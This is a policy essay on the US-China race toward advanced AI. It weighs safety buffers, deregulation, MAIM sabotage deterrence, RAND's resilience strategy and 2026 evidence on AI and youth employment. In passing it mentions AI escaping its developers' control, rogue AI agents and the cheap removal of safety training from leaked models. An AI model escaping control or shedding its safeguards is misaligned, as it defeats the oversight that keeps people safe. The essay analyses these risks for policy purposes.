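A six-month lead may allow only two months of safety work, or just one month if the rival is moving at double speed. If Chinese spies had also stolen secrets worth three months of progress, the United States would have about two weeks.

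Aschenbrenner asks for a two-year lead because the United States could then stop for six months while China worked at double speed, and still be 12 months ahead. But the actual lead in late 2026 is about four to nine months, and even a nine-month lead would be gone after a pause of four and a half months if China doubled its speed.

Building the lead also reduces the time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four generations separate today's AI from the dangerous stage, and that each lasts six months at an ordinary pace but three in a race. Racing then removes 12 months of study to gain a pause of two to six months at the end. The trade could still be worthwhile, because results from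 weaker systems often fail to carry over to stronger ones, and because stronger AI can do some of the safety research. But each month of the pause would have to be as useful as two to six ordinary months, depending on the pause's length.

More time for AI research would not help prevent every catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several that could happen even if engineers solved alignment, such as a preventive war or a small group using obedient AI to seize power. Guarding against those requires laws and negotiations, which AI research can't speed up much.

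A buffer also helps only if the government is willing to use it for safeguards. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot" and intends to keep it that way. If the lead is that large, the country has room for some of the safeguards he rejects, but otherwise it has little buffer to use. Hegseth's memo also seems at odds with Aschenbrenner's plan, unless by "alignment" he meant only agreement within the department.

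The buffer argument is still a good one, but it supports protecting a lead better than it supports speed. Keeping spies out of American laboratories would lengthen the lead without taking time away from safety research, and limits on China's access to chips would, in principle, do the same. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that days before Trump's Shenzhen speech, the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. However, such limits feed Chinese suspicions. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner had expected a security clampdown, but American policy had drifted towards commercial deals and looser export controls.

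### Whether dropping safeguards helps

The administration hopes to stay ahead partly by removing rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this trade-off the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that it makes sense only if a temporary gain in speed gives a lasting lead, if rules slow companies down enough to matter, and if being first adds more security than poorly tested AI takes away.

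On the first condition, Abiri cites Stanford's index for 2025, in which the gap in test scores between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Chinese models have since stayed several months behind, although the narrowing had suggested that the American lead was ending. A good imitator can follow closely for years without overtaking, so a lead can last a long time while remaining short.

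Abiri's evidence on how much rules burden companies is weaker. In a pilot of the US government's risk-management framework for AI, 67% of participating companies said it had streamlined their internal reviews. But the framework is voluntary, and companies may find binding rules less convenient. Abiri also notes that the American drug regulator cut its median approval time from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months by 2012. So reviews can become much faster, but a 9.9-month review would still be longer than America's lead in AI.

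Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they finished a security assessment. The case shows, as Abiri argues, that American companies' Chinese rivals also have rules to follow. But it also supports the case for racing, because it shows that a single assessment can take as long as the lead that racers want to protect. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later got through a standard filing process within weeks, so a well-designed system need not be that slow.

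Abiri's most convincing argument is about security. AI models are files that can be leaked or stolen. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, developers quickly built many others from it, and researchers have shown that removing a model's safety training is cheap once they have a copy. A hostile government therefore doesn't need to win the race, because it can take the winner's model and alter it. This will be easier if the winner skipped security to save time, so being first under those conditions doesn't keep anyone safe.

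But Abiri's objection is to careless racing. It has less force if a government keeps strict rules on theft and biological weapons, drops the rest, and enforces the rules it keeps even when they cause delays. The Action Plan does contain measures to protect American AI from theft and to invest in biosecurity.

### Getting through the uncertain years

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for a fast and fairly open race in order to shorten the period of guessing before human-level AI arrives. Her case doesn't depend on an American victory. She compares the period of guessing with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

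Kreps also expects human-level AI to help once it arrives. It could forecast how a blockade would affect the other country's politics, or how sanctions would hurt the country imposing them. Governments and companies could each build their own forecasting systems and agree on common assumptions and tests without sharing their code. Two leaders in a crisis would then have roughly the same picture of where it was heading. Kreps concedes that the systems' mistakes could compound, especially if leaders treated the forecasts as neutral truth.

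The proposal depends more on openness than on speed. Kreps assumes that governments can see things like test results and the scale of each other's training runs, but admits that a country that opens up may lose out to one that doesn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to make countries more secretive, because each wants to stop the other from copying its ideas. Trump's remark that a leader doesn't "open it up" suggests they are right. The early Cold War doesn't settle the matter, because countries were also racing to build atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles, so it is hard to say how much of the danger came from ignorance and how much from the weapons.

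Kreps also assumes that full human-level AI is 15 to 30 years away. Moving faster might then spare the world a decade of suspicion, but it would save little time if that level is only a year or two away, as Miles Brundage forecasts in the same volume. Knowing more about a rival also calms a government only if the information is reassuring. A government that could see its rival was a month from a decisive advantage would have more reason to attack than one that was still guessing. Kreps makes a strong case against secrecy, but openness would also help if countries developed AI more slowly.

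### Medicine, growth and defence

The simplest reason to go fast is that AI could do a great deal of good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they acknowledge that AI that could do most human work, and did what people wanted, might greatly speed up economic growth, cure diseases and slow ageing, and that it would be better to have these benefits sooner. In its Action Plan, the administration promises new drugs, materials and ways to harness energy, adding up to "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". If AI might cure a disease in three years, a further two-year delay could be fatal for someone who has it.

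This is a reason to move quickly, but hardly one to beat China. A cancer drug works just as well in Ohio if a laboratory in Shanghai finds it first, although American companies would make less money from it. Racing also puts the benefits at risk if it makes a catastrophe more likely.

Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, and a catastrophe at the start would wipe them all out. Waiting one year would forfeit a fiftieth of the total, so it would be worth it if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. A patient with five years to live would lose a fifth of their benefits, so waiting would be worth it for them only if it lowered the chance by close to 20 points. People who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about speed, because they give different weight to those who are ill now and those who will be alive in 50 years.

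The loss also depends on what a slowdown covers. If it applied only to superintelligence projects, as Katzke and Futerman propose, companies could keep using today's AI to look for new drugs. The world would lose only the discoveries that need far more capable AI, though those might be the biggest ones.

Military benefits are different because military strength is relative. If the United States slows down alone, it may fall behind, which is what Hegseth fears. If China slows down too, neither loses ground to the other, though both give up AI that might have helped against terrorists or other states. Defence is therefore a strong reason not to slow down alone, but a much weaker reason to refuse a joint slowdown that China would honour.

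## The case for deterrence and resilience

A government that expects no treaty and doubts that anyone can win the AI race safely still has two options. It can threaten to wreck any rival project that aims at dominance, or it can make its own country hard to harm.

### What MAIM threatens

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to gain sole control of the most powerful AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is complete. The sabotage might start with covert interference and cyberattacks and end with physical attacks on data centres. The three want the United States to keep developing AI and to use it to strengthen its economy and armed forces. They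 would also keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

The threat is aimed mainly at what its proponents call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next generation of AI, and not at ordinary AI products. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives two reasons for rivals to stop such a project. It might turn a small lead into a decisive advantage, or its developers might lose control of it. Promises of good intentions could calm only the first fear, because even allies would have reason to worry about a loss of control.

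In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the original paper's prediction that states will behave this way from its recommendation that they should. The prediction rests on motive and means. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no great power would trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it. As for means, frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have poor security, the supply of the best chips is fragile, and fixing these weaknesses would slow a developer down.

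The paper presents MAIM as the situation AI powers are already in. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote more cautiously that they expected MAIM to become the default as countries recognized the possibility. The cautious version is easier to believe because a threat can't deter a government that hasn't noticed it, and an American administration that felt deterred would probably not advertise its pursuit of global dominance in AI.

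The recommendation is to replace an unspoken temptation to sabotage with a more predictable arrangement. States would tell each other which activities they would not tolerate and agree on a series of escalating responses, starting with small ones. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let each other inspect them. They would also avoid protecting them too well, because each side's safety is supposed to come from its ability to disable the other's project.

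### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would still have enough weapons to destroy it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD effective. They find that most of these features are absent or doubtful in AI sabotage.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | AI sabotage |
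|---|---|---|
| Red line | A nuclear launch is unmistakable | AI improves gradually |
| Warning | States can see missiles coming | Projects may be hidden, and outsiders struggle to judge what an AI can do |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | Attackers may disguise themselves |
| Survival | Enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate | Nobody knows if the means to respond would survive |
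| Success | Retaliation almost certainly works | Developers may rebuild or move a damaged project |
| Control | Warheads do nothing by themselves | AI may escape its developers' control |
| Understanding | Both sides know the logic | Governments have yet to adopt it |

Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong test. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM depends on prevention, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could identify the saboteur.

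That partly answers the points about attribution and survival. But a saboteur still has to know when to act and has to do enough damage, and its rival has to understand the threat beforehand. Attribution also matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge, because they want the first, mild acts of sabotage to communicate growing alarm. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, the developer may blame its own engineers.

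Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, raises a deeper objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. MAD kept the peace because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Secure nuclear forces let a frightened government wait, but MAIM would deliberately keep AI projects easy to attack, and a government that waited too long might lose its chance to strike.

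Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, and they say it would need to hold only for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they could verify. That aim is reasonable, but it means the success of nuclear deterrence is very little evidence that MAIM would work.

### Knowing when to strike

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, another political scientist, doubts that either government could see enough of the other's work to use such a threat safely. He writes that American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence. Or they might miss a new model design that put China far ahead.

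A government that counted only chips and data centres could miss better algorithms. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a model that cost far less than comparable American models and needed much less infrastructure. Arnold adds that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and that Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. More spying would help, but it could raise tensions because spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to steal from it.

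Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has 20 large AI projects and one is a bid for dominance. Analysts recognise a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless projects. On average, they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two in three alarms will be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for this. They argue that frightened governments would act on bad intelligence with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least encourages them to talk and to open their projects to each other. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, but Arnold worries that it might take only days.

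They are right that the temptation to attack doesn't come from MAIM. But a government that has announced a policy of sabotage will have plans ready and a reputation for toughness to protect, which makes a false alarm more likely to lead to an attack. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in an earlier essay.

Better intelligence would not settle which AI projects to forbid. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that fully automated AI research is about the last point at which a rival could still react. An earlier limit would also cover ordinary products, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its initial training, in ways they did not foresee.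 And a determined state could advance in steps so small that none seemed worth fighting over.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can still deter rivals. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their limits through talks, and mild sabotage could show that a rival had crossed one.

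The power grid is an easier case, though, because a national blackout is so dramatic that a state can recognise a violation even if its threshold is vague. If AI does 70% of a laboratory's research this month and 75% the next, nothing dramatic has happened. A vague threshold may make the developer more cautious, but it doesn't help officials in the threatening government decide when to carry out the threat.

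### Whether sabotage would be enough

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it. Developers keep saved versions of their models and can restore one made before the damage. Attackers would struggle to damage enough hardware, since a country's AI chips are spread over many sites and operators. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged and slowed each other's AI projects but never halted AI development. Abecassis admits this is a small sample.

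Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that the threat would change a racer's mind. Stopping costs a country its AI project, and being sabotaged costs it roughly the same, so it might as well continue and hope. How far this is true depends on how reliably sabotage works. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to the country that gets it, that trying for it costs 5, and that sabotage succeeds with probability *q*:

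average gain from trying = 100 × (1 − *q*) − 5

The country does better by trying unless sabotage works more than 95% of the time. If its rivals did further harm worth 100 whenever they sabotaged it successfully, the average gain would fall to 100 × (1 − *q*) − 5 − 100*q*, and sabotage that worked more than 47.5% of the time would be enough to deter it.

These numbers are invented, but they show why Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on threats against targets other than AI, which would be much more dangerous. Abecassis concedes that leaders who are more cautious than the formula assumes might give up at a lower risk of failure. But leaders might also accept more risk if they thought that coming second meant the end of their state.

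Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a country that refuses to stop. If rivals make their most severe threats against the riskiest methods, a developer has a reason to choose safer ones. It will also have to protect its data centres with money it could have spent on research. And if it fortifies them while rejecting inspections and ignoring mild sabotage, everyone will know that it means to dominate.

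The last of these arguments runs into the security dilemma. A laboratory may strengthen its security to keep out criminals and terrorists or to hide a bid for superintelligence, and the two look alike from outside. The paper that proposed MAIM also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Yet Delaney says that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a laboratory is doing and disrupt it without missiles. If Chinese intelligence can sabotage a model, it can probably steal it too, and perhaps other thieves can as well.

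### Threatening a nuclear power

A country may not believe the threat of sabotage at all. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide that they would rather risk American domination than risk nuclear war to prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. If that threat deters cyberattacks on the power grid, it might also deter China from sabotaging American data centres.

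Mazarr and his colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to block the attack, so the threat of attack could encourage a developer to hurry.

Hendrycks and Khoja think an escalation ladder solves much of this problem, because a state can show its resolve with small steps before it threatens large ones. They also expect attitudes to change. Launching missiles at a data centre seems outrageous now, but mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe the attempt to dominate everyone else.

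The ladder does make the threat more believable at the bottom, where sabotage is deniable and does limited damage. Higher up, sabotage would do more to stop a project, but a nuclear power is less likely to believe that anyone would dare. Demands for inspection have a similar weakness, which Abecassis calls circular. A state is supposed to threaten sabotage to get inspections, but without inspections it can't reliably tell when a project has crossed the line.

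Some governments may not want to sabotage a rival's AI development. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans get to human-level AI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. In that case they would want American laboratories to keep running so that they could spy on them. In the same volume, James Fearon argues that even an extraordinary arms industry built with AI would not give a country much power to coerce North Korea, as long as North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. A Chinese government that agreed would have little reason to risk a war by sabotaging an American data centre.

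### Riding out the transition

Mueller considers how a country can stop others from attacking its AI projects, which is the opposite problem from MAIM. The country can protect the projects so well that an attack would probably fail. It can threaten to retaliate, although this works badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Or it can make peace more attractive, for instance by sharing technology.

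The first of these approaches is central to a strategy that Mueller later developed at RAND with David Frelinger. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or restrict its pace.

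Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. A country with a resilient AI industry, like one with secure nuclear forces, would be under less pressure to act quickly, and a rival would gain less by attacking it. Under Mazarr's related proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and would watch closely for Chinese advances and for accidents. It would also disperse and defend its data centres, improve cybersecurity and prepare essential services to keep working during an attack. MAIM, by contrast, would leave data centres exposed.

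Brian Jackson, also at RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that countries should measure their success by what remains of AI's benefits after accidents and misuse. He thinks resilience could even help a country win. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one country gains 100 a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to accidents and misuse, while another starts two years later, gains the same amount each year and loses only 20. The second country's total net benefit would catch up eight years after the first one started. A government that thinks about AI this way has less reason to panic about coming second.

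Resilience works best if AI improves gradually, which Mazarr expects. He thinks superintelligence will come in many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment will let one country dominate. He also reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking show no fear that a moment of defeat is approaching. But he grants that a sharp threshold, or a mistaken belief in one, could change this. Defences take time to build, and although Fearon is confident that countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons will exist, he says it would help if the defender had time to adjust.

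Dispersing and fortifying data centres could also make China suspect a secret bid for superintelligence, even if the United States only wanted to protect the centres. Mazarr proposes offsetting this suspicion with transparency and a promise not to attack. Such promises will be hard to believe while Washington says it is seeking global dominance, and Mazarr admits that they could not overcome the distrust by themselves.

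The Rideout strategy also does not slow AI development, so companies would remain under the same pressure to shorten their safety tests. A well-prepared country could recover from a cyberattack or a rogue AI agent that shut down its power stations for a week, but not from a permanent loss of control over AI. Mazarr includes work on alignment and control in his programme, but that work would still have to keep up with AI development.

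### When deterrence would slow both countries down

Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. To simplify, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will take action that delays the American project by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%.

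The percentages are personal judgments, and small changes to them make a large difference. The result would be 39% if each were ten points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower. But the calculation shows that fear and sabotage are not enough, because the United States also has to back down. It could instead retaliate or move its work to better-protected sites. The more resilient it became in the way RAND suggests, the less pressure it would feel to give in.

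If China sabotaged American laboratories while racing ahead with its own AI projects, Washington would probably escalate. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would also accept limits on its own development in return for an American slowdown. That seems plausible if China mainly fears losing control of AI, which a Chinese project could cause as easily as an American one, but if it mainly fears American dominance, it might prefer to use the delay from sabotage to catch up.

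MAIM could also slow both countries without a formal agreement, if each avoided fully automated AI research because it expected the other to sabotage it. Both could keep building better models with human researchers in charge, so deterrence would limit only the most dangerous kind of acceleration.

For a broader slowdown, Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Those are easier to monitor and stop, but drawing the line there would delay some of AI's benefits. His essay begins with a 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and said its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Under such a plan, governments first agree to slow down, then use the threat of force to hold each other to it. Delaney thinks any such balance,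 whether it began with a treaty or sabotage, would be unlikely to last unless each side could verify that the other was complying.

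## Whether job losses give both states a reason to slow down

Mass unemployment gives the two governments the least obvious reason to negotiate of any AI danger, though it is probably the easiest for voters to picture. Job loss is mainly a domestic harm, which both states can suffer without either harming the other. Like road deaths, it is a problem each government can try to reduce without the other's consent.

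Companies in one country could use AI to undercut companies in the other, causing job losses there. American manufacturing towns lost jobs to Chinese imports in a similar way after 2001, in what economists call the China Shock. But a government can respond to cheap imports with tariffs, without any agreement about AI.

Limits on frontier development, including a freeze on new models, would prevent only the job losses that require more capable AI than companies have now. Companies could go on adopting today's models for years, so to protect jobs soon, governments would have to slow adoption, for example by taxing automation or restricting lay-offs.

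### How a domestic harm could need a joint answer

If one government slows AI adoption alone, its companies' costs stay high while their foreign competitors' costs fall, so the country may lose exports and some companies may leave. Its armed forces may also fall behind, because they draw on the same technology. Even countries with no hope of leading in AI face this pressure. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry, calls the net effect on jobs uncertain and notes that 62% of French people think AI puts jobs at risk. But it also warns that France could fall behind its competitors, and says the state should help companies adopt AI and help affected workers change occupation.

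An invented example shows when this pressure would justify a pact. Suppose that adopting AI widely brings a country 2 in growth and costs it 3 in unrest, leaving it worse off by 1. If both countries slow adoption, each gets 0. A state that slows alone loses 4 in companies, exports and military strength. A state that adopts alone gets an extra *g* because its rival has fallen behind. If *g* is 0, the payoffs are these, with the American number first:

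| | China slows | China adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| **US adopts** | −1, −4 | −1, −1 |

If China slows, the United States gets 0 by slowing and −1 by adopting, so it slows. If China adopts, the United States gets −4 by slowing and −1 by adopting, so it adopts. This is a trust dilemma, but the United States does better by slowing only if it puts the chance of Chinese restraint above three in four, whereas one in nine was enough with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs. The threshold is higher here because a country that slows alone gets −4, while a pact would improve each country's payoff by only 1.

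If *g* is 4, adopting alone becomes the best outcome of all:

| | China slows | China adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 0, 0 | −4, 3 |
| **US adopts** | 3, −4 | −1, −1 |

The United States and China each now do better by adopting AI, regardless of what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with a payoff of −1 when they could have had 0.

The game changes when *g* exceeds 1, the point at which the gain from a rival's weakness outweighs the net damage of adoption. If the two countries cared only about prosperity, *g* might be small or even negative, since a poorer China would buy fewer American goods. Military rivalry makes *g* larger, so the argument from unemployment depends partly on the security dilemma. Two friendly countries with the same job losses could find it much easier to agree on a remedy.

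The loss from slowing down alone also matters. If it were 0.5 instead of 4, and *g* were 0, each government would slow down regardless of what the other did, and they would not need a pact. NonZero's early essay on Chinese bots assumed something like this when it argued that America could lose the contest by creating chaos at home.

All these results also depend on the assumption that the harm from unrest outweighs the benefit of growth. If that harm were 1 instead of 3, adoption would leave both countries better off, and neither would want to slow down for the sake of jobs.

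### What the 2026 data show

The most detailed evidence comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The paper sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

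The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in its sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to where each group started, employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than in the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and the declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them.

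Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents big firms, than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

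The same pattern appears in France in a milder form. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The study estimated that there were 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

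Remote work might explain much of this. *The Broken Ladder*, by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, covers 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, Lambert and Schindler found that AI exposure and remote work each seem to predict falls in junior hiring when examined separately, but the effect of AI largely disappears when they are examined together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the pattern they found remains after they adjust for remote work.

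The effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring are hard to separate because the jobs most exposed to AI also tend to be the ones most easily done remotely. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in French office jobs, and treats remote work as a sign that a job is easy to automate. If that is right, controlling for remote work could hide part of AI's effect. But managers may also avoid hiring beginners they would have to train over video calls, which would reduce junior hiring even without AI.

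The Canadian evidence is the most reassuring. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette found for Statistics Canada that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. A second Statistics Canada study, which CityNews covered in November in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), suggests that young people may be having more trouble finding work, but not necessarily because of AI. Head Topics, another news site, reported that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, a decline that is hard to attribute to the technology. The Bank of Canada also sees little sign of a large effect, though its *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* mentions hints that some people are finding it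 harder to get work in the most exposed occupations.

Mass unemployment has not appeared in any of these countries. AI has probably made it harder for some graduates to get a first job, at least in the United States, but that is a weak reason for a government to hold back an industry it considers vital to national security.

### Whether the past is a guide

The figures describe what companies had done with AI by the middle of 2026, but the argument for slowing down is about what companies will do next. Genre and Parpais report that the roughly 7,000 firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will outdo people at almost all computer work by the end of 2027, which implies a far more drastic effect.

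Most economists would point out that earlier technologies destroyed jobs without raising unemployment for long. New tools make some workers more productive, create new kinds of business and lower prices, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things. Whether an occupation shrinks depends on demand for what it produces. If AI lets each programmer write twice as much software, companies will need fewer programmers unless customers want at least twice as much.

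Ferguson recounts the historian Matthew Lowenstein's less comforting comparison of people to horses. For a long time new technology made horses more useful, and the number on American farms reached roughly 20 million between 1910 and 1920. By 1974 engines had cut it to 1.6 million. The example shows that a long rise in demand can end abruptly, although people, unlike horses, own things, vote and can learn new trades. We can't tell from the payroll data whether demand for workers is about to fall this way, but the data suggest that the first signs would appear in hiring, so governments might get some warning.

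### Public pressure in the two countries

Unrest may begin before unemployment rises. Ferguson observes that Americans are turning against AI before it has affected them much. In one 2026 poll, two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the pace of AI development and 76% thought AI needed regulation. The worry crosses party lines, with 60% of Trump voters sharing it. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has said that AI is "working against the working man". In 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion.

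Besides fearing job losses, people object to data centres' use of resources and worry about AI's effect on their children. Public pressure could indirectly affect American policy towards China. If voters forced the American government to slow down, it would want China to slow down too. But China would have little reason to agree, because it could benefit from the American slowdown without giving anything in return.

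None of the employment studies above covers China, where youth unemployment was high before AI could have caused much of it. In June 2023, when Chinese companies had barely begun to offer chatbots to the public, the National Bureau of Statistics put unemployment among urban 16-to-24-year-olds at a record 21.3%. The bureau then stopped publishing the figure for several months and resumed with a new series that excludes students. That suggests officials find the subject politically sensitive, and further job losses among graduates would presumably worry them.

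So far Beijing has responded by adopting AI quickly and trying to manage the consequences. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI Plus" plan that aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also tells officials to assess the risks to employment, support training in AI skills and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. Washington is not slowing down either.

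In the invented example, a government adopts AI if it thinks the benefits outweigh the unrest, if it wants to exploit its rival's restraint, or if it would gladly slow down but doubts that its rival would. Its current behaviour looks the same in all three cases, so the fact that both governments are adopting AI doesn't show that they think it is worth the unrest. Reassurance that the rival would also slow down would change a government's mind only in the third case.

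### Taxes, transfers and retraining

Even if AI destroys many jobs, slowing it down may be a poor remedy. Adoption creates wealth that a government can tax and pass on to the people who lose out, whereas a slowdown gives up that wealth. Suppose, in the invented example, that transfers cost 0.5 and reduce the harm from unrest from 3 to 1. Adoption then leaves the country ahead by 0.5, and its government has no reason to seek a pact over jobs. The United States and China are better placed than most countries to fund such transfers, because the companies that profit from AI are often their own and therefore easier to tax.

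Governments can also respond to job losses with remedies narrower than a slowdown. If firms have stopped hiring beginners, for example, a government can subsidise first jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge gained through formal education while complementing knowledge gained through experience. If so, subsidised first jobs would give young workers the experience they most need and ensure that firms still had experienced staff in 20 years.

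Retraining is less certain to work. Ferguson quotes the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who argues that AI is a general substitute for mental work: "Whatever you retrain for, it's improving at that too." If Shumer is right, an accountant who loses their job and spends two years learning to program may find that programming jobs are gone too. Transfers don't depend on people finding new jobs, but they require much more money and a political majority willing to provide it.

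The speed of job losses is the best argument for a slowdown. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI will eliminate 40% of the jobs in an occupation where 2.5% of workers retire each year. Over 16 years, employers could make the whole cut by not replacing retirees. That would be hard on young people looking for work, but nobody would lose a job. Over four years, retirements would cover only 10 of the 40 percentage points, and employers would have to dismiss people to cover the other 30. A slowdown that stretched the change to eight years would reduce the dismissals to 20 points and give the government four more years to set up its programmes.

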